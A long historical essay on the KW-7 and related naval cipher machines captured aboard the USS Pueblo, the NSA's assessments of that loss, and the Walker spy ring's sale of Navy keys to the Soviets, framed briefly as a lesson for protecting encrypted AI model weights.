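# The USS Pueblo's KW-7 cipher machines, the Walker spy ring's keys, and encrypted AI model weights

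## How cipher machines and changing keys protected naval messages

On 23 January 1968 North Korean forces captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship working near the port of Wonsan. The ship carried ten cipher machines, and according to Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo*, the crew ran out of time to destroy them all. The National Security Agency (NSA), which designs and evaluates the US government's ciphers, judged that it could tolerate the loss, because an enemy with a machine but no key still could not read the messages. The agency did not know that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union the month before. AI companies now face a similar question if they encrypt a model and place it on hardware that a thief or a hostile state may seize. The model is safe for as long as the key is, and it is not obvious how long that will be.

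Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up an AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. They are stored in a computer file, which a developer can encrypt like any other. A program uses a published method to combine the file with a key, which is a secret string of digits. The file on the disk then looks like random data until someone applies the key. Some newer processors also keep the data encrypted in memory while they work on it, which is called confidential computing. In both cases, security depends on keeping the key secret, even if outsiders know the method. Navy operators of the 1960s relied on the same principle, but they set their keys by hand, plugging in one cable at a time.

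### The KW-7 and the machines around it

The KW-7 was wired between a teleprinter and a radio, and it enciphered each character the operator typed before transmission. According to Crypto Museum's *KW-7*, the NSA developed the machine around 1960 and Honeywell built it in Tampa, Florida, at a price of $4,500. The US armed forces, other NATO countries, Australia, New Zealand and several European foreign ministries used it. In the US Navy it carried messages between ship and shore and from ship to ship. Crypto Museum's estimate of 38,000 machines goes back to a forecast in David Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973), a set of once-secret lectures for NSA employees, so it is better taken as the planned inventory than as a count.

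The KW-7 was a fully electronic machine that enciphered and transmitted a message at the same time. The older KL-7 used wired rotors, and its operator enciphered a message first, then passed the result to someone else to transmit. Crypto Museum calls the KW-7 the KL-7's successor, which is right about the technology, but the machines did different jobs, and the KL-7 stayed in service with NATO and many army units.

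The older equipment for teletypewriter traffic was a rotor machine called the KW-9, which Boak remembers as a "trouble-maker", and a range of machines that read random characters from a paper tape and used each character only once. The tapes gave excellent security, but a roll lasted less than three hours on a line that ran continuously, and in practice only two or a few more stations could share a tape. The KW-7 let hundreds of stations communicate using a common key.

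Other machines from the Pueblo's cipher room have names that follow an NSA scheme. K means the machine does the enciphering itself, L means ordinary letters, W means teletypewriter text, G means key generation, and R in third place means a receiver.

- The KL-47 was the Navy's heavier and more expensive version of the KL-7, and the two could read each other's messages.
- The KWR-37 received the fleet broadcast, a stream of enciphered text that shore stations sent to all ships for 23 hours and 55 minutes of every day. Its key, as Jerry Proc, in *KWR-37 (JASON)*, explains, was a punched card that operators changed daily.
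- The KG-14 was a key generator, and it too had a reader for punched cards.

### One day on a KW-7 network

A destroyer, a supply ship and a shore station might share a KW-7 network. Every KW-7 has the same logic, the fixed method built into its circuits for turning text and a key into cipher. The key is a secret setting that changes, and a machine cannot decipher a message without it. Each of the three stations is a holder, meaning that it is entitled to have the network's key. Each has a copy of the same key list, a printed sheet of the settings the network uses over a stated period.

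The key for a KW-7 changed every day at midnight. To set the new key, the operator unlocked the door on the front of the machine and plugged thirty cables into numbered sockets, following that day's line on a list. Operators on other ships and ashore plugged in the same pattern, which stayed in force for 24 hours. The time from one change of key to the next is called the cryptoperiod. Plugging in the cables by hand took 10 to 15 minutes, according to Proc's *KW-7 (Orestes)*. If an operator crossed two cables, the station could not communicate with the others until someone found the mistake. Later versions of the machine had a removable plug-block, so an operator could wire the next day's key on a spare block and swap it in within seconds.

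To send a message, the operator holds down a button for a few seconds while a noisy electronic component in the machine produces random characters. The machine transmits these characters by radio and also feeds them into its own circuits, so it and every receiving machine start from the same point. Each machine then generates a long stream of ones and zeros, called the key stream, which depends on the day's cables and the random characters. The sender's machine adds the key stream to the text digit by digit, giving 0 where the two digits are equal and 1 where they differ. If the text is 10110 and the key stream is 01101, the cipher is 11011. The receiver's machine adds the same key stream to the cipher and gets back 10110.

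The random start is meant to keep two messages from using the same key stream. If they did, an eavesdropper could add the two enciphered messages together, which would cancel the key stream and leave the sum of the two original texts. An analyst can often separate those texts. Boak told his students that reusing a one-time key reduces its security to approximately zero.

The KW-7's daily setting was a pattern of thirty cables plugged into thirty sockets. According to Crypto Museum, which relies on John Savard's provisional reconstruction from a declassified repair manual, the cables connected a shift register (a row of 39 electronic cells whose contents move along step by step) to the circuits that combined those contents into key stream. The cables can be arranged in 30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1 ways, or about 2.7 × 10³², though some of these patterns may be equivalent in effect. A computer trying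 a million settings a second, roughly the speed Boak had in mind for his opponents, would need some 8 × 10¹⁸ years to try them all. A competent analyst would instead look for a shortcut in the logic, and a large number of settings doesn't protect against that.

The random characters at the start of each message are not secret, because anyone who records the whole transmission has them. The recording does not include the day's cable pattern, which is given by a single line of the key list. That line can therefore be used to decrypt every message that any station on the network sent that day.

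The Navy therefore changed the key often and kept each network small. Once a key's cryptoperiod ends, the key is superseded. It cannot decrypt the next day's messages, but it can still decrypt recorded messages from its own day. Most American keys in Boak's time lasted 24 hours, and some codes changed every six hours. The changes limited how much text an analyst had to work on and how much any one loss could expose. Separate networks had separate keys, so a key list lost in the Pacific did not expose messages in Europe. For this reason, Boak called the popular idea of "breaking the U.S. code" "sheer nonsense". The only comparable catastrophe he could picture was an undetected penetration of the places where the NSA produced or stored its key lists and codes.

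The NSA could replace affected keys early, but only if someone noticed the loss and reported it. In 1965 a courier aircraft crashed with about a ton of cryptographic material. By Boak's account, the damage to security was negligible because the NSA replaced the material before any of it came into use.

### Why the designers assumed capture

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography that listed six requirements for a good cipher system. One was that the system should not have to be secret, and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known. The principle does not require anyone to publish the design. Petitcolas, who put the original article online, reads it as an instruction to designers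 to treat the method as public while inventing it.

Boak gave the practical case for the rule. The NSA expected a cipher machine to serve for 15 to 20 years, and in that time enemies overrun military units, aircraft crash in hostile territory and people defect. Guarding the machines could not prevent every such loss, and the agency could not afford to replace 25,000 KL-7s each time one went missing. So it made security depend on the keys, which are cheap to print and quick to change. Its engineers had already done this with the KL-7. Rijmenants (2025) writes that they designed it to resist attack even by someone who had its technical details. The reasoning applied even more strongly to the KW-7, because it was meant for forward units and the United States also supplied its logic to Australia, New Zealand and all of NATO. Crypto Museum, citing the NSA's damage assessment of 1969, reports that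 the KW-7's designers had anticipated capture.

The NSA still classified its machines and made its customers pay for guards and vaults. Boak explained that the principle that losing a machine does no harm applies to machines in good order. Machines fail, sometimes in ways that weaken the cipher without interrupting the messages, and operators make mistakes. An eavesdropper who understands the machine's logic can exploit lapses that others might never recognise. Boak added that an analyst who does not know how a system works generally cannot even begin to attack it. The NSA therefore wanted to keep its machines secret as an additional protection, but did not want to rely on that secrecy.

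Kerckhoffs also said that keys should be easy to remember without written notes. The KW-7 could not meet this requirement because operators could not memorise a new pattern of thirty cables every day for every network, so each holder needed a paper copy of the key. The use of paper was partly the users' choice. Boak recalls that they disliked punched key cards and asked for a machine they could set from a printed sheet, but that by the time of his lectures they were asking for cards. Cards arrived in the late 1970s and ended wiring mistakes, but someone still had to store them and hand them over, and a dishonest custodian could copy them.

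### What an eavesdropper needs

An outsider who wanted to read a message from the destroyer had to bring four things together:

- the logic of the KW-7, from a captured machine or from manuals and drawings good enough to build a copy;
- the key in force on that network on that day;
- the recorded traffic, that is, the enciphered message as the outsider had intercepted and stored it, with the random characters at its start;
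- knowledge of which network and which date the recording belonged to, so as to pick the right line from the right list.

The Navy could do little to stop adversaries from recording its encrypted messages. Boak estimated that the Soviet interception effort employed more people than the American and British efforts combined, with listening posts on land, at sea, in the air and in orbit. His colleagues held that any deliberate transmission can be intercepted, since a signal that nobody could pick up would not reach its addressee either. A message's network and date were hardly better protected. Call signs and routing marks revealed much, and the KW-7 stopped transmitting between messages, so a listener could tell when each one began and ended. Some operators covered the gaps by holding the send button down with a rubber band. An adversary who had everything except the name of the network could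 try a day's key on one recording after another until readable text came out.

That left the logic and the key, each worth much less without the other. An adversary who captures a KW-7 without a key list mainly learns how the Americans engineered it. A key list without the logic is a table of socket numbers, and Boak expected a stolen key to be generally of little use to an analyst who didn't know how the machine worked. The dangerous case is when a single adversary has both the device and the key that fits it, which may be called a joint compromise.

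An adversary must record radio signals when they are sent, but can get the machine and the key months later, in either order. A superseded key still decrypts recorded messages that were sent under it, so the delay matters only if the messages lose value in the meantime. Some soon lose all their value, as in Boak's example of an artillery spotter, who no longer cares whether his call for fire is secret once the shell has landed. Others lose very little. Boak put the value of some Top Secret messages close to infinite, and the NSA wanted ciphers that would protect those for centuries.

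## What was captured on the Pueblo and why the NSA judged it tolerable

The NSA repeatedly assessed the damage from the Pueblo's capture over eighteen months, and three of its reports contain the main argument. The earliest, *Assessment of the Loss of the USS Pueblo* (1968), went to the heads of the other intelligence agencies in May 1968. The crew were still prisoners in North Korea, so the agency had little evidence beyond what they had radioed during the attack. North Korea released them in December, and interviewers from the NSA and the Navy questioned them until 10 January 1969. *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, written that February, is based on their accounts and is by far the most detailed report. In July 1969 the agency's deputy director, Louis Tordella, signed the three-page *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969).

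All three held that losing the machines posed little or no danger to future American messages. They disagreed about what else North Korea had captured, because the agency learned only from the crew how much of the ship's cipher material had survived.

### The condition of the machines

North Korea took all ten of the ship's cipher machines: two KW-7s, one KL-47, three KWR-37 receivers and four KG-14 key generators. The crew had damaged most of them and thrown a few circuit boards out a porthole, but they left the rest of the broken parts on the deck.

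The crew badly smashed one KW-7, pulling out its circuit boards, knocking the components off them and driving a fire axe into the front panel. The other was almost intact. Its boards had hit the wall but kept their components, and its chassis was undamaged. In both machines, the crew left in place the two boards with the shift register and the circuits that the day's cables connect to it, but smashed the plug-blocks that hold those cables. One crewman thought the North Koreans could get the better machine working again, except for its plug-block. A plug-block contains only wiring, so it was probably one of the easier parts to replace. The crew also left a kit of spare KW-7 parts untouched.

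The Pueblo carried seven maintenance manuals, three of them for the KW-7. Crewmen tore up three or four but burned none, and could not say afterwards which ones they had torn. The NSA assumed that the North Koreans had pieced the scraps together. Interrogators later showed prisoners pages from two of the KW-7 manuals, so those two had probably survived intact.

The North Koreans also learned about the KW-7 by interrogating the crew. One crewman who knew the machine first drew a simplified diagram, with omissions and mistakes that his interrogators did not notice. In later sessions an electronics expert pointed out the mistakes. When the crewman pleaded a poor memory, the expert showed him the manual's diagrams of the key generator and asked him to explain them. The crewman also sketched a KW-7 key list and described how and when operators changed the key. The NSA estimated that the technicians'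 explanations had saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. It did not think the technicians had revealed anything that the North Koreans couldn't eventually have worked out from the hardware and the manuals.

From all this the agency concluded it was "highly probable" that North Korea had at least one working KW-7, one KWR-37 and one KG-14. It was less sure about the KL-47, because the crew had broken up its rotors. No member of the crew saw a repaired KW-7, but the inference that North Korea had a working one is good, since it had an undamaged chassis, spare components, diagrams and men who could explain them. The North Koreans publicly displayed secret documents from the ship but kept the cipher equipment out of sight, and the NSA took this as a sign that they knew its value.

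### The keys aboard

Navy headquarters in Japan had told the ship to keep keys for January, February and March 1968. The keys consisted of fifteen key lists, for two KW-7 networks and three KL-47 networks, and six books of punched cards for an intelligence broadcast that the ship received on its KWR-37s. In May 1968 the NSA still thought, based on the ship's messages, that the crew had probably destroyed most of this material. The crew later said they had burned some lists and cards but couldn't say which, so the agency had to assume that North Korea held all of them.

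The interviews also revealed a loss that nobody in Washington had suspected. The ship still had superseded keys from November and December 1967, including many for networks and broadcasts that were not on the list she was to keep for this voyage. She had 22 superseded key lists and 36 books of superseded cards, far more than her current stock. Navy rules required the officer in charge of the keys to destroy each month's material by the 15th of the following month. The November keys were more than five weeks overdue on the day of the capture, and the December keys had fallen due while the ship was at sea. Washington normally sent each ship a list of what to destroy, but the Post Office had returned the Pueblo's list undelivered. The rules required the officer to destroy the keys even without the list.

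The inventory in the NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* includes five KW-7 networks.

| KW-7 network | Copies of each key list | Messages | Key lists lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force, ship to ship | 600 | high | November |
| Pacific task force | 600 | high | November |
| Pacific ship to shore, with a command post | 600 | high | November |
| Worldwide emergency and back-up | 1,800 | low | November, December, January, later months |
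| Pacific special intelligence (Top Secret) | 50 | high | November, December, January, later months |

The Navy had no message counts for its KW-7 networks and described their traffic only as "high" or "low". The NSA estimated from the counts for the other machines that the November and December keys exposed about 117,000 messages, nearly four in five of them from broadcasts that ships received on the KWR-37.

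These were the messages of every station on the networks concerned, whether or not the Pueblo had sent or received them. An early, undated NSA paper, *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, wrongly predicted that in the worst case an enemy could read only "the few messages" to and from the ship. By February 1969 the agency had corrected the mistake and counted every message that any holder had enciphered with the lost keys.

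### The argument

The NSA's case for tolerating the loss has four premises:

- The agency designed the KW-7 to stay secure after an enemy had captured one.
- The logic of the machine does not open any message without the key.
- The agency withdrew the keys that the ship had carried.
- The enemy has no other source of keys.

If all four are true, an enemy with a repaired KW-7 can study it for years and still read nothing that the Navy sends after the change of keys. The argument covers only future messages. It also leaves out what an enemy might gain from the machine besides reading American messages, and the agency was much more worried about that.

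### Designing for capture

In February 1969, Howard Barlow, the NSA's head of communications security, replied to Pentagon research officials who had asked whether the agency would speed up work on new equipment because of the Pueblo. According to the NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a chapter of the agency's internal history, Barlow repeated its standing policy that the daily keys should keep messages secure even when an enemy had a machine. For this reason, the agency's standard assessment "always concluded" that the hardware did not need emergency replacement.

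Earlier losses show that the NSA followed this policy in practice. The agency noted in its February report that eight KW-7s had already gone missing in Southeast Asia, and it presumed that an enemy had obtained four of them. It therefore knew before January 1968 that a KW-7 might have been captured, and it had kept the machine in service. The Pueblo was different because the loss was certain and the manuals and technicians were captured along with the machines.

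Tordella claimed that the cipher would withstand an analyst who had the machine, which does not follow merely from expecting to lose one. He wrote that all American machines had been "specifically designed to withstand attacks using such information". The declassified reports do not include the analysis behind this claim, so outside readers must take it largely on trust. Barlow's word "always" is also a little worrying, since an assessment that always reaches the same conclusion may be based more on policy than on the facts of the case.

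The NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, completed in March 1969, was more careful than Tordella had been. It acknowledged that knowledge of the logic could help an enemy plan attacks on the cipher if computers ever became powerful enough. It stated that an enemy would need to "have or recover" the key, where recovering it means working it out from the enciphered messages. Barlow and Tordella had both agreed to the report, according to a covering memorandum from the NSA (1969).

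Some indirect evidence supports Tordella. The KL-47 was older than the KW-7, and the NSA thought it almost certain that the Soviets already knew how it worked, since NATO countries alone held some 10,000 of the equivalent KL-7 machines. The agency wrote in February 1969 that in recent operations Soviet intelligence had tried to get the KL-47's key lists and rotors but had shown no interest in the machine. If knowing the machine's logic had been enough to read KL-47 messages, the Soviets would have had much less reason to seek the key lists. This evidence covers only one machine, and a spy service may collect keys simply because that is quicker than analysis. Still, the Soviets' behavior is what one would expect if the design worked as the NSA intended.

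### What the logic is worth without a key

The NSA was right that the logic alone opens no messages, and it never had reason to withdraw that claim. But the logic does save an enemy a great deal of work. The agency wrote that a captured KG-14 would spare the Soviets years of costly labour working out how the cipher was made. They could then read everything enciphered with any KG-14 key card they later obtained, as long as they had also recorded the transmission and the KW-37 transmission that controlled it.

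An enemy with a steady supply of keys could read the messages at once if it had the machine, but might not be able to read them for years without it. An estimate of the damage should therefore multiply the value of those messages by the chance that an enemy gets the keys, which gives zero only if that chance is assumed to be zero.

### The case that the technology was a grave loss

The NSA both protected American communications and read foreign ones, and people who considered the effect on the second job took a much darker view of the Pueblo's capture. *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* (U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence, January 2026), by the command historian Lori Stewart, quotes an evaluation written after the crisis. According to the evaluation, the United States had probably kept the loss of specific messages small. But it described the probable loss of the machines' logic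 as "a major intelligence coup without parallel in modern history", and concluded that the loss of technology and doctrine might have a major long-term effect.

NSA reports gave grounds to worry that adversaries would copy the American designs and make their own messages harder to read. The KG-14 made heavy use of alarm circuits, which detect faults in the machine. The Soviets had paid too little attention to such circuits until recently, and the agency expected the captured machines to speed up their work on them. It also expected the Communist countries to adapt features of the KW-7 for their own ciphers. North Korea could not yet manufacture such precise parts, but the agency thought it could build something simpler on the same principles within a few years.

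Barlow told the Pentagon that the NSA "greatly regretted" the loss of the technology, even though it planned no emergency change of hardware. General Marshall Carter, the NSA's director, testified to a House subcommittee in March 1969 that the captured logic could help Communist cryptologists forecast future American designs, and that they could use some of the engineering in their own next generation of machines. In May 1968, the NSA had said that the loss to its interception of foreign signals would be "very severe" in the worst case, but had described the damage to American communications as minor and mostly temporary.

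Much of the alarm concerned documents rather than cipher machines. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) quotes an NSA historian who called the seizure "everyone's worst nightmare". It reports that North Korea obtained up to 80 percent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard, and that the crew had destroyed only 5 percent of the electronic gear beyond repair. In the March 1969 report, the 5 percent figure refers to the radio receivers and other interception equipment. The documents described which foreign signals the Americans could intercept and understand, and the NSA called their loss unprecedented in the history of American cryptology.

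The harm from the capture is hard to assess. Stewart writes that intelligence officials saw the North Koreans change their communications security afterward in ways that would make interception harder. The NSA was more cautious in March 1969, observing that foreign communications change all the time, so it would be extremely difficult to attribute any particular change to the Pueblo. The blog flyingpenguin quotes a reference in the 1969 House hearings to a "great difference of opinion at high intelligence levels" over how serious the loss had been.

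The disagreement doesn't affect the NSA's argument about American messages. The captured machines could have taught the Soviets to build better ciphers without helping them read any US Navy messages. The NSA judged only the effect on American messages tolerable, meaning that the KW-7 could stay in service. It did not consider the loss of the ship as a whole tolerable.

### Withdrawing the keys

On 24 January, the day after the capture, every holder of the ship's KW-37, KW-7 and KL-47 keys received an order to stop using them. The NSA replaced the keys for later months, and Tordella reported that all reserve material had been replaced by 1 March 1968. This part of the argument is strong for future messages, because a captured key that no station has used or ever will use cannot decrypt any messages. The only material the NSA could not replace at once was some hand codes and authentication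 tables (lists that let one station check another's identity by radio), which too many units held. It told their holders to use them as little as possible in the meantime, and it saw no sign that an enemy was exploiting them.

Changing the keys could not protect messages that had already been sent. Anyone with the captured key lists and a working machine could read any recorded traffic from November, December and the first 24 days of January. In this joint compromise, North Korea lacked only the recorded traffic. The NSA did not believe that North Korea could have intercepted and stored American messages on anything like the necessary scale. It knew that the Soviet Union could, and described the Soviets as engaged in a "massive collection effort". Whether an enemy could read those messages therefore depended on whether North Korea shared the keys with the Soviets, which the Americans could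 not control.

Tordella added the condition that the Soviets must have recorded the traffic "in a time-accurate format". To decipher part of the near-continuous fleet broadcast, a listener has to line it up with the right stretch of key stream, which would be much harder without reliable times on the recording. But a professional interception service would normally note those times.

When a key is lost, officials can review the messages sent with it to see what the enemy may have learned, and warn anyone whose plans are affected. In January 1968 nobody did this for the messages of November and December, because the NSA presumed that the Pueblo's custodian had destroyed the old keys, as the rules required. It learned otherwise only after the crew came home eleven months later. By then, Tordella wrote, much of the broadcast material no longer existed, and no one could evaluate the damage. The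 agency never learned whether the 117,000 messages contained anything that mattered.

The presumption was reasonable insofar as an experienced custodian had the rule in front of him. It was also easy to check, because a custodian had to report the destruction to higher headquarters, and the list that the Post Office had returned undelivered was a sign of a problem with this ship's paperwork. A review that assumed the worst would have taken the Navy some staff time. The NSA did assume the worst about the keys for January and later months, and benefited from doing so.

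Tordella also played down the loss of the January keys, calling it "largely academic" because North Korea had apparently captured the deciphered messages anyway. That is correct for the intelligence broadcast, because the ship had a printed copy of everything it carried from 5 to 23 January, but not for the KW-7. According to the February report, almost no messages had reached the Pueblo through any other system that month, so there were hardly any deciphered KW-7 messages aboard. Yet the ship held the January key lists for two KW-7 networks, one of which carried a high volume of Top Secret intelligence. With those lists, anyone who had recorded the two networks' traffic could have read messages that were not captured in deciphered form.

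### Keys from another source

The NSA's conclusion also depended on the enemy having no other source of keys. Its reports never state this premise outright, and they contain the main objection to the conclusion. In February 1969 the agency wrote that the Communists "would have to have the cryptographic key" to exploit American communications, which it called unlikely but said had to be recognised as possible. It wrote that the loss of the KW-7 had no direct effect on American security but "provides an immediate means to exploit any key lists the enemy may acquire", and that North Korea itself might try to obtain such lists by subversion or by breaking in.

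The capture also made that premise less safe. The ship carried general publications about how the Navy managed its keys. They listed several thousand editions of American and allied keying material by their short official titles, with the purpose of each, the dates when it was in force and the units that held it. They also described how the Navy distributed and accounted for keys, and gave the addresses of places that stocked reserves. The NSA pointed out that someone would need this information "to mount a penetration" of the system for distributing keys. An enemy could also use it to work out which transmissions to record for any key he obtained.

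The agency knew that the Soviets had recently been trying to buy or steal key lists, and it predicted that Communist attempts to get American keys would become more intense, more systematic and more effective. This prediction seems inconsistent with the word "unlikely" in the same report. The agency did not estimate how likely the attempts were to succeed or say how it would know if they had.

One of the machines did have a safeguard against a leaked key. Besides its daily punched card, the KW-37 system needed a second secret component, a small printed wiring board called the Card Reader Insert Board (CRIB), which fitted inside the card reader. Thirteen allied countries had the KW-37, but only Americans held the CRIB, so an enemy who obtained a key card would also need the board to read American messages immediately. The NSA listed this among the reasons the loss of the KWR-37 was less serious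 than that of the KG-14.

On the Pueblo the boards were inside the receivers. The crew took them out, peeled the wiring from its metal backing and hammered both pieces. But the pieces stayed on the ship, and the NSA judged that someone could reconstruct the wiring from them. Its inventory of the January keying material that North Korea captured also lists one CRIB. Because cards and boards were separate objects, the second secret could protect messages from a thief who stole only the cards. It could not protect them from someone who captured the receiver and then bought cards elsewhere, if the Navy kept using a board with the same wiring. The Pueblo's capture had just made this possible. The NSA described no comparable second secret for the KW-7, so a single line of the key list was enough for that machine.

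The agency's wording shifted as the reports went up the chain. In February 1969 it called the threat from the loss of the equipment "minimal". In March it said the threat ranged "from zero to minimal". In July Tordella wrote in his fourth paragraph that the absolute threat to future communications in these systems was "zero", and in his seventh that the overall threat was "minimal". These statements can be partly reconciled, because "zero" refers to the loss of the equipment by itself, and the machine's logic alone would not let an enemy read messages. But the seventh paragraph also said that detailed knowledge of American practice would "greatly facilitate exploitation of key acquired from clandestine procurement". Since an enemy might acquire keys that way, the loss carried more than zero risk, though a busy reader would probably remember only the "zero".

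The condition was already met when Tordella signed the report on 28 July 1969, because Walker had been selling the Navy's keys to the Soviet Union for more than a year and a half.

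## How the Walker ring copied and sold the keys

Walker began spying by walking into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a Navy key list, but sources disagree about when. Boris Solomatin, who ran the KGB's Washington station, told the journalist Pete Earley in *Boris Solomatin Interview* that the visit was in October 1967. Crypto Museum gives December 1967. According to Station HYPO, Walker approached the embassy in late 1967 and left a package of KW-7 keys at a hiding place in the Virginia countryside in early January 1968, before North Korea captured the Pueblo later that month. A volume of the NSA's internal history, released by the government's declassification appeals panel, ISCAP, gives the latest date, with Walker first contacting the Soviets in January 1968.

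Solomatin is the only one of these sources who was there. He kept no diary, and he spoke as an old man still loyal to his service, but he told Earley he could never forget the date because of what followed. The Independent also gives October, but it relies partly on a Naval Institute article in which Solomatin appears, so it may not be separate evidence. Walker claimed he could not remember the date. He had a motive to be vague, because he defended himself by saying that the Pueblo's capture had already given away the first keys he sold. By every date except the NSA's, he approached the Soviets before North Korea captured the ship.

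A monthly key list for one of the American cipher machines persuaded the KGB to trust Walker. A station chief did not normally speak to volunteers who came in off the street, but Solomatin did so because Walker showed him the list, according to his account published by Crime Library. Intelligence services often sent false traitors to embassies, but Solomatin knew of no service that had used cipher material as bait, because even a fake sample was too dangerous to hand over.

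### The ring and its access

Walker was then based in Norfolk, Virginia. According to the NSA's history, he worked as an operator in communications centres and as a cipher technician. He rose to chief warrant officer and once ran the radio operations of a nuclear-armed submarine. By 1970 he was chief instructor at the Navy's radioman school in San Diego, where he met Jerry Whitworth, a radioman with a Top Secret clearance. Walker retired in 1976 and lost his own access to keys, but by then Whitworth was stealing them for him.

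*United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth, Defendant-appellant* (Boochever, 1988), the federal appeals court opinion upholding Whitworth's conviction, describes his part in the ring. Walker made his proposal in a San Diego restaurant in September 1974. Whitworth had left the Navy that June and was working part-time as a pilot. Walker told him the buyers were allies such as Israel, or private publishers such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*. Whitworth agreed to rejoin the Navy to steal for him in return for half the proceeds. In February 1975 Walker gave him $4,000 and told him to photograph cipher material and anything else sensitive that crossed his desk.

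| Whitworth's post | His access | Deliveries to Walker | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Garcia, Indian Ocean, 1975–76 | supervisor of technical control | April 1976 | $18,000 |
| Aircraft carrier Constellation, 1976–78 | supervisor of cipher equipment and keys | seven, August 1976 to July 1978 | $76,000 |
| Supply ship Niagara Falls, 1978–79 | chief radioman and custodian of keys used on a number of ships | four, September 1978 to August 1979 | $124,000 |
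| Alameda Naval Air Station, California, 1979–82 | head of the telecommunications centre for most of the period | six, January 1980 to September 1982 | $110,000 |
| Aircraft carrier Enterprise, 1982–83 | classified messages and cipher material | June 1983, partly repeated in April 1984 | none |

With the first $4,000, these payments to Whitworth come to $332,000, the figure prosecutors used at his trial. The NSA's history puts his total at about $400,000 and Walker's at more than $1 million. The Soviets paid Whitworth more for one year on the Niagara Falls than for two on the Constellation, probably because on that supply ship he had charge of other ships' keys as well as his own ship's. But the payments were irregular, and the court did not break them down by item.

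Walker also recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defense contractor, and in 1983 his son Michael, who stole documents from the Navy. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Walker and Whitworth were the ring's main members, and they had the training and the posts needed to obtain the keys.

In May 1984 Whitworth began writing to the FBI under the name RUS. He admitted selling Top Secret key lists and technical manuals and offered to help expose the ring in return for immunity. The FBI answered through classified advertisements in the *Los Angeles Times*, but in August he backed out because he thought nobody was likely to learn of his part if he kept quiet. In November Walker's former wife Barbara, who had known about the spying almost from the start, reported him. Walker's Soviet handlers had warned him that she was a weak link, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest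 Betrayal* (2014).

FBI agents tapped Walker's telephone, and on 19 May 1985 they followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of Michael's stolen documents beside a utility pole. They arrested him at a motel early the next morning. Whitworth, the last of the four, was arrested on 3 June. Walker pleaded guilty and testified against Whitworth. Walker was sentenced to life in prison and Whitworth to 365 years.

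### What they sold

According to the NSA's history, the whole operation was "built around supplying used KW-7 key", but the ring also sold keys for the KW-37 (the fleet broadcast system, whose shipboard receiver was the KWR-37), the KL-47 and a key generator called the KG-13. After many denials, Walker also admitted selling keys for Nestor, a family of speech encryption devices that American forces used in Vietnam.

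The ring could not get the keys used for special intelligence, the material that comes from intercepting foreign signals, because no member was cleared for it. The Navy units that handled this material used separate keys, so the NSA thought it unlikely that the Soviets had read those units' messages with the ring's help. The Pueblo, by contrast, had carried the key lists for a network of this kind.

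The ring also sold the logic of some machines. Whitworth's prosecutors accused him of passing on repair diagrams along with key cards. Earl Clark, who had spent more than thirty years at the NSA, told the jury that an enemy could use such diagrams to build a similar machine fairly quickly. He called them "more valuable than the machine itself", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Case Jury Gets Look at Military Secrets Scrambler*. As a prosecution witness, Clark had every reason to stress the harm, but North Korea's interrogators had also worked from repair diagrams when they questioned the Pueblo's crew. A radioman who photographed both the diagrams and the keys could give an enemy a machine's logic and its keys without anyone capturing a machine.

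Cipher Machines and Cryptology reports that Walker also sold repair and maintenance manuals for the KL-47, and that an Army warrant officer, Joseph Helmich, separately sold the Soviets manuals and key lists for the same family of machines. At Whitworth's trial, prosecutors showed a flat metal device from the Walker investigation that was smaller than a cigarette pack. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that FBI analysts had concluded the KGB made it to help the Soviets reproduce a Navy cipher machine. That machine was probably the KL-47, because its security depended partly on the secret wiring of its removable rotors.

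These sales do not settle whether the Soviets could rebuild a KW-7 in 1968. Whitworth only began stealing for Walker in 1975.

### Copying and delivering the keys

The Navy sent out each key list before its period began, and the custodian locked it away until then. According to the NSA's history, the custodian had 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired. Within that time Walker or Whitworth copied the list, then destroyed the original as required, so his destruction report was true. The Pueblo's rules allowed until the 15th of the following month to destroy a key.

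Copying the keys took little skill because a photograph could record both the socket numbers on a key list and the holes in the paper cards that, according to Proc, the last version of the KW-7 used. Whitworth photographed material inside a van in the parking lot of the Alameda air station, and the Soviets paid $10,000 towards the van. FBI agents who searched his mobile home found two miniature cameras and 76 unused rolls of film.

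Whitworth handed the film to Walker in person, often while on leave. Walker passed it on about twice a year, either by leaving it at a hiding place near Washington or by meeting a Soviet officer, sometimes in Vienna. To reach a hiding place, he drove a roundabout route that could take four hours. He left his package in one spot and collected his money from another.

Keys could therefore take months to reach the Soviets. During Whitworth's two years on the Constellation, he met Walker about every four months. A key that he copied on the day it expired would have waited an average of two months for their next meeting and another three for Walker's next exchange with the Soviets. The total wait would have averaged five months, with a maximum of about ten, not counting the time to carry the film to Moscow. Walker could skip the first wait while he was still in the Navy, but even then his deliveries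 were months apart, according to the NSA's history.

Mistakes lengthened the delay. In February 1984 Walker's Soviet contact told him that the photographs he had delivered the previous June, of messages from the Enterprise, were too blurry to use. Whitworth had kept copies of the messages and photographed them again, and Walker delivered the new film in April. By then Whitworth had been out of the Navy for six months.

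### How old the keys were on arrival

The NSA's history states that the ring supplied used keys and calls the result "hardly a real-time operation". This is the strongest evidence available, because NSA historians could draw on classified files and wrote after Walker had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. The dates in the appeal decision also support this. A KW-7 key lasted one day, so a courier who made deliveries to the Soviets twice a year would mostly have been carrying expired keys.

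The sources that suggest fresher keys mostly concern Walker's first visit. Solomatin says Walker brought a monthly list, and the Independent writes that his sample included the Navy's latest codes. A monthly list sold mid-month would include the settings for the rest of that month. The Soviets may therefore have held some KW-7 or other keys that were still in use in late 1967, though neither source says which month's list Walker brought.

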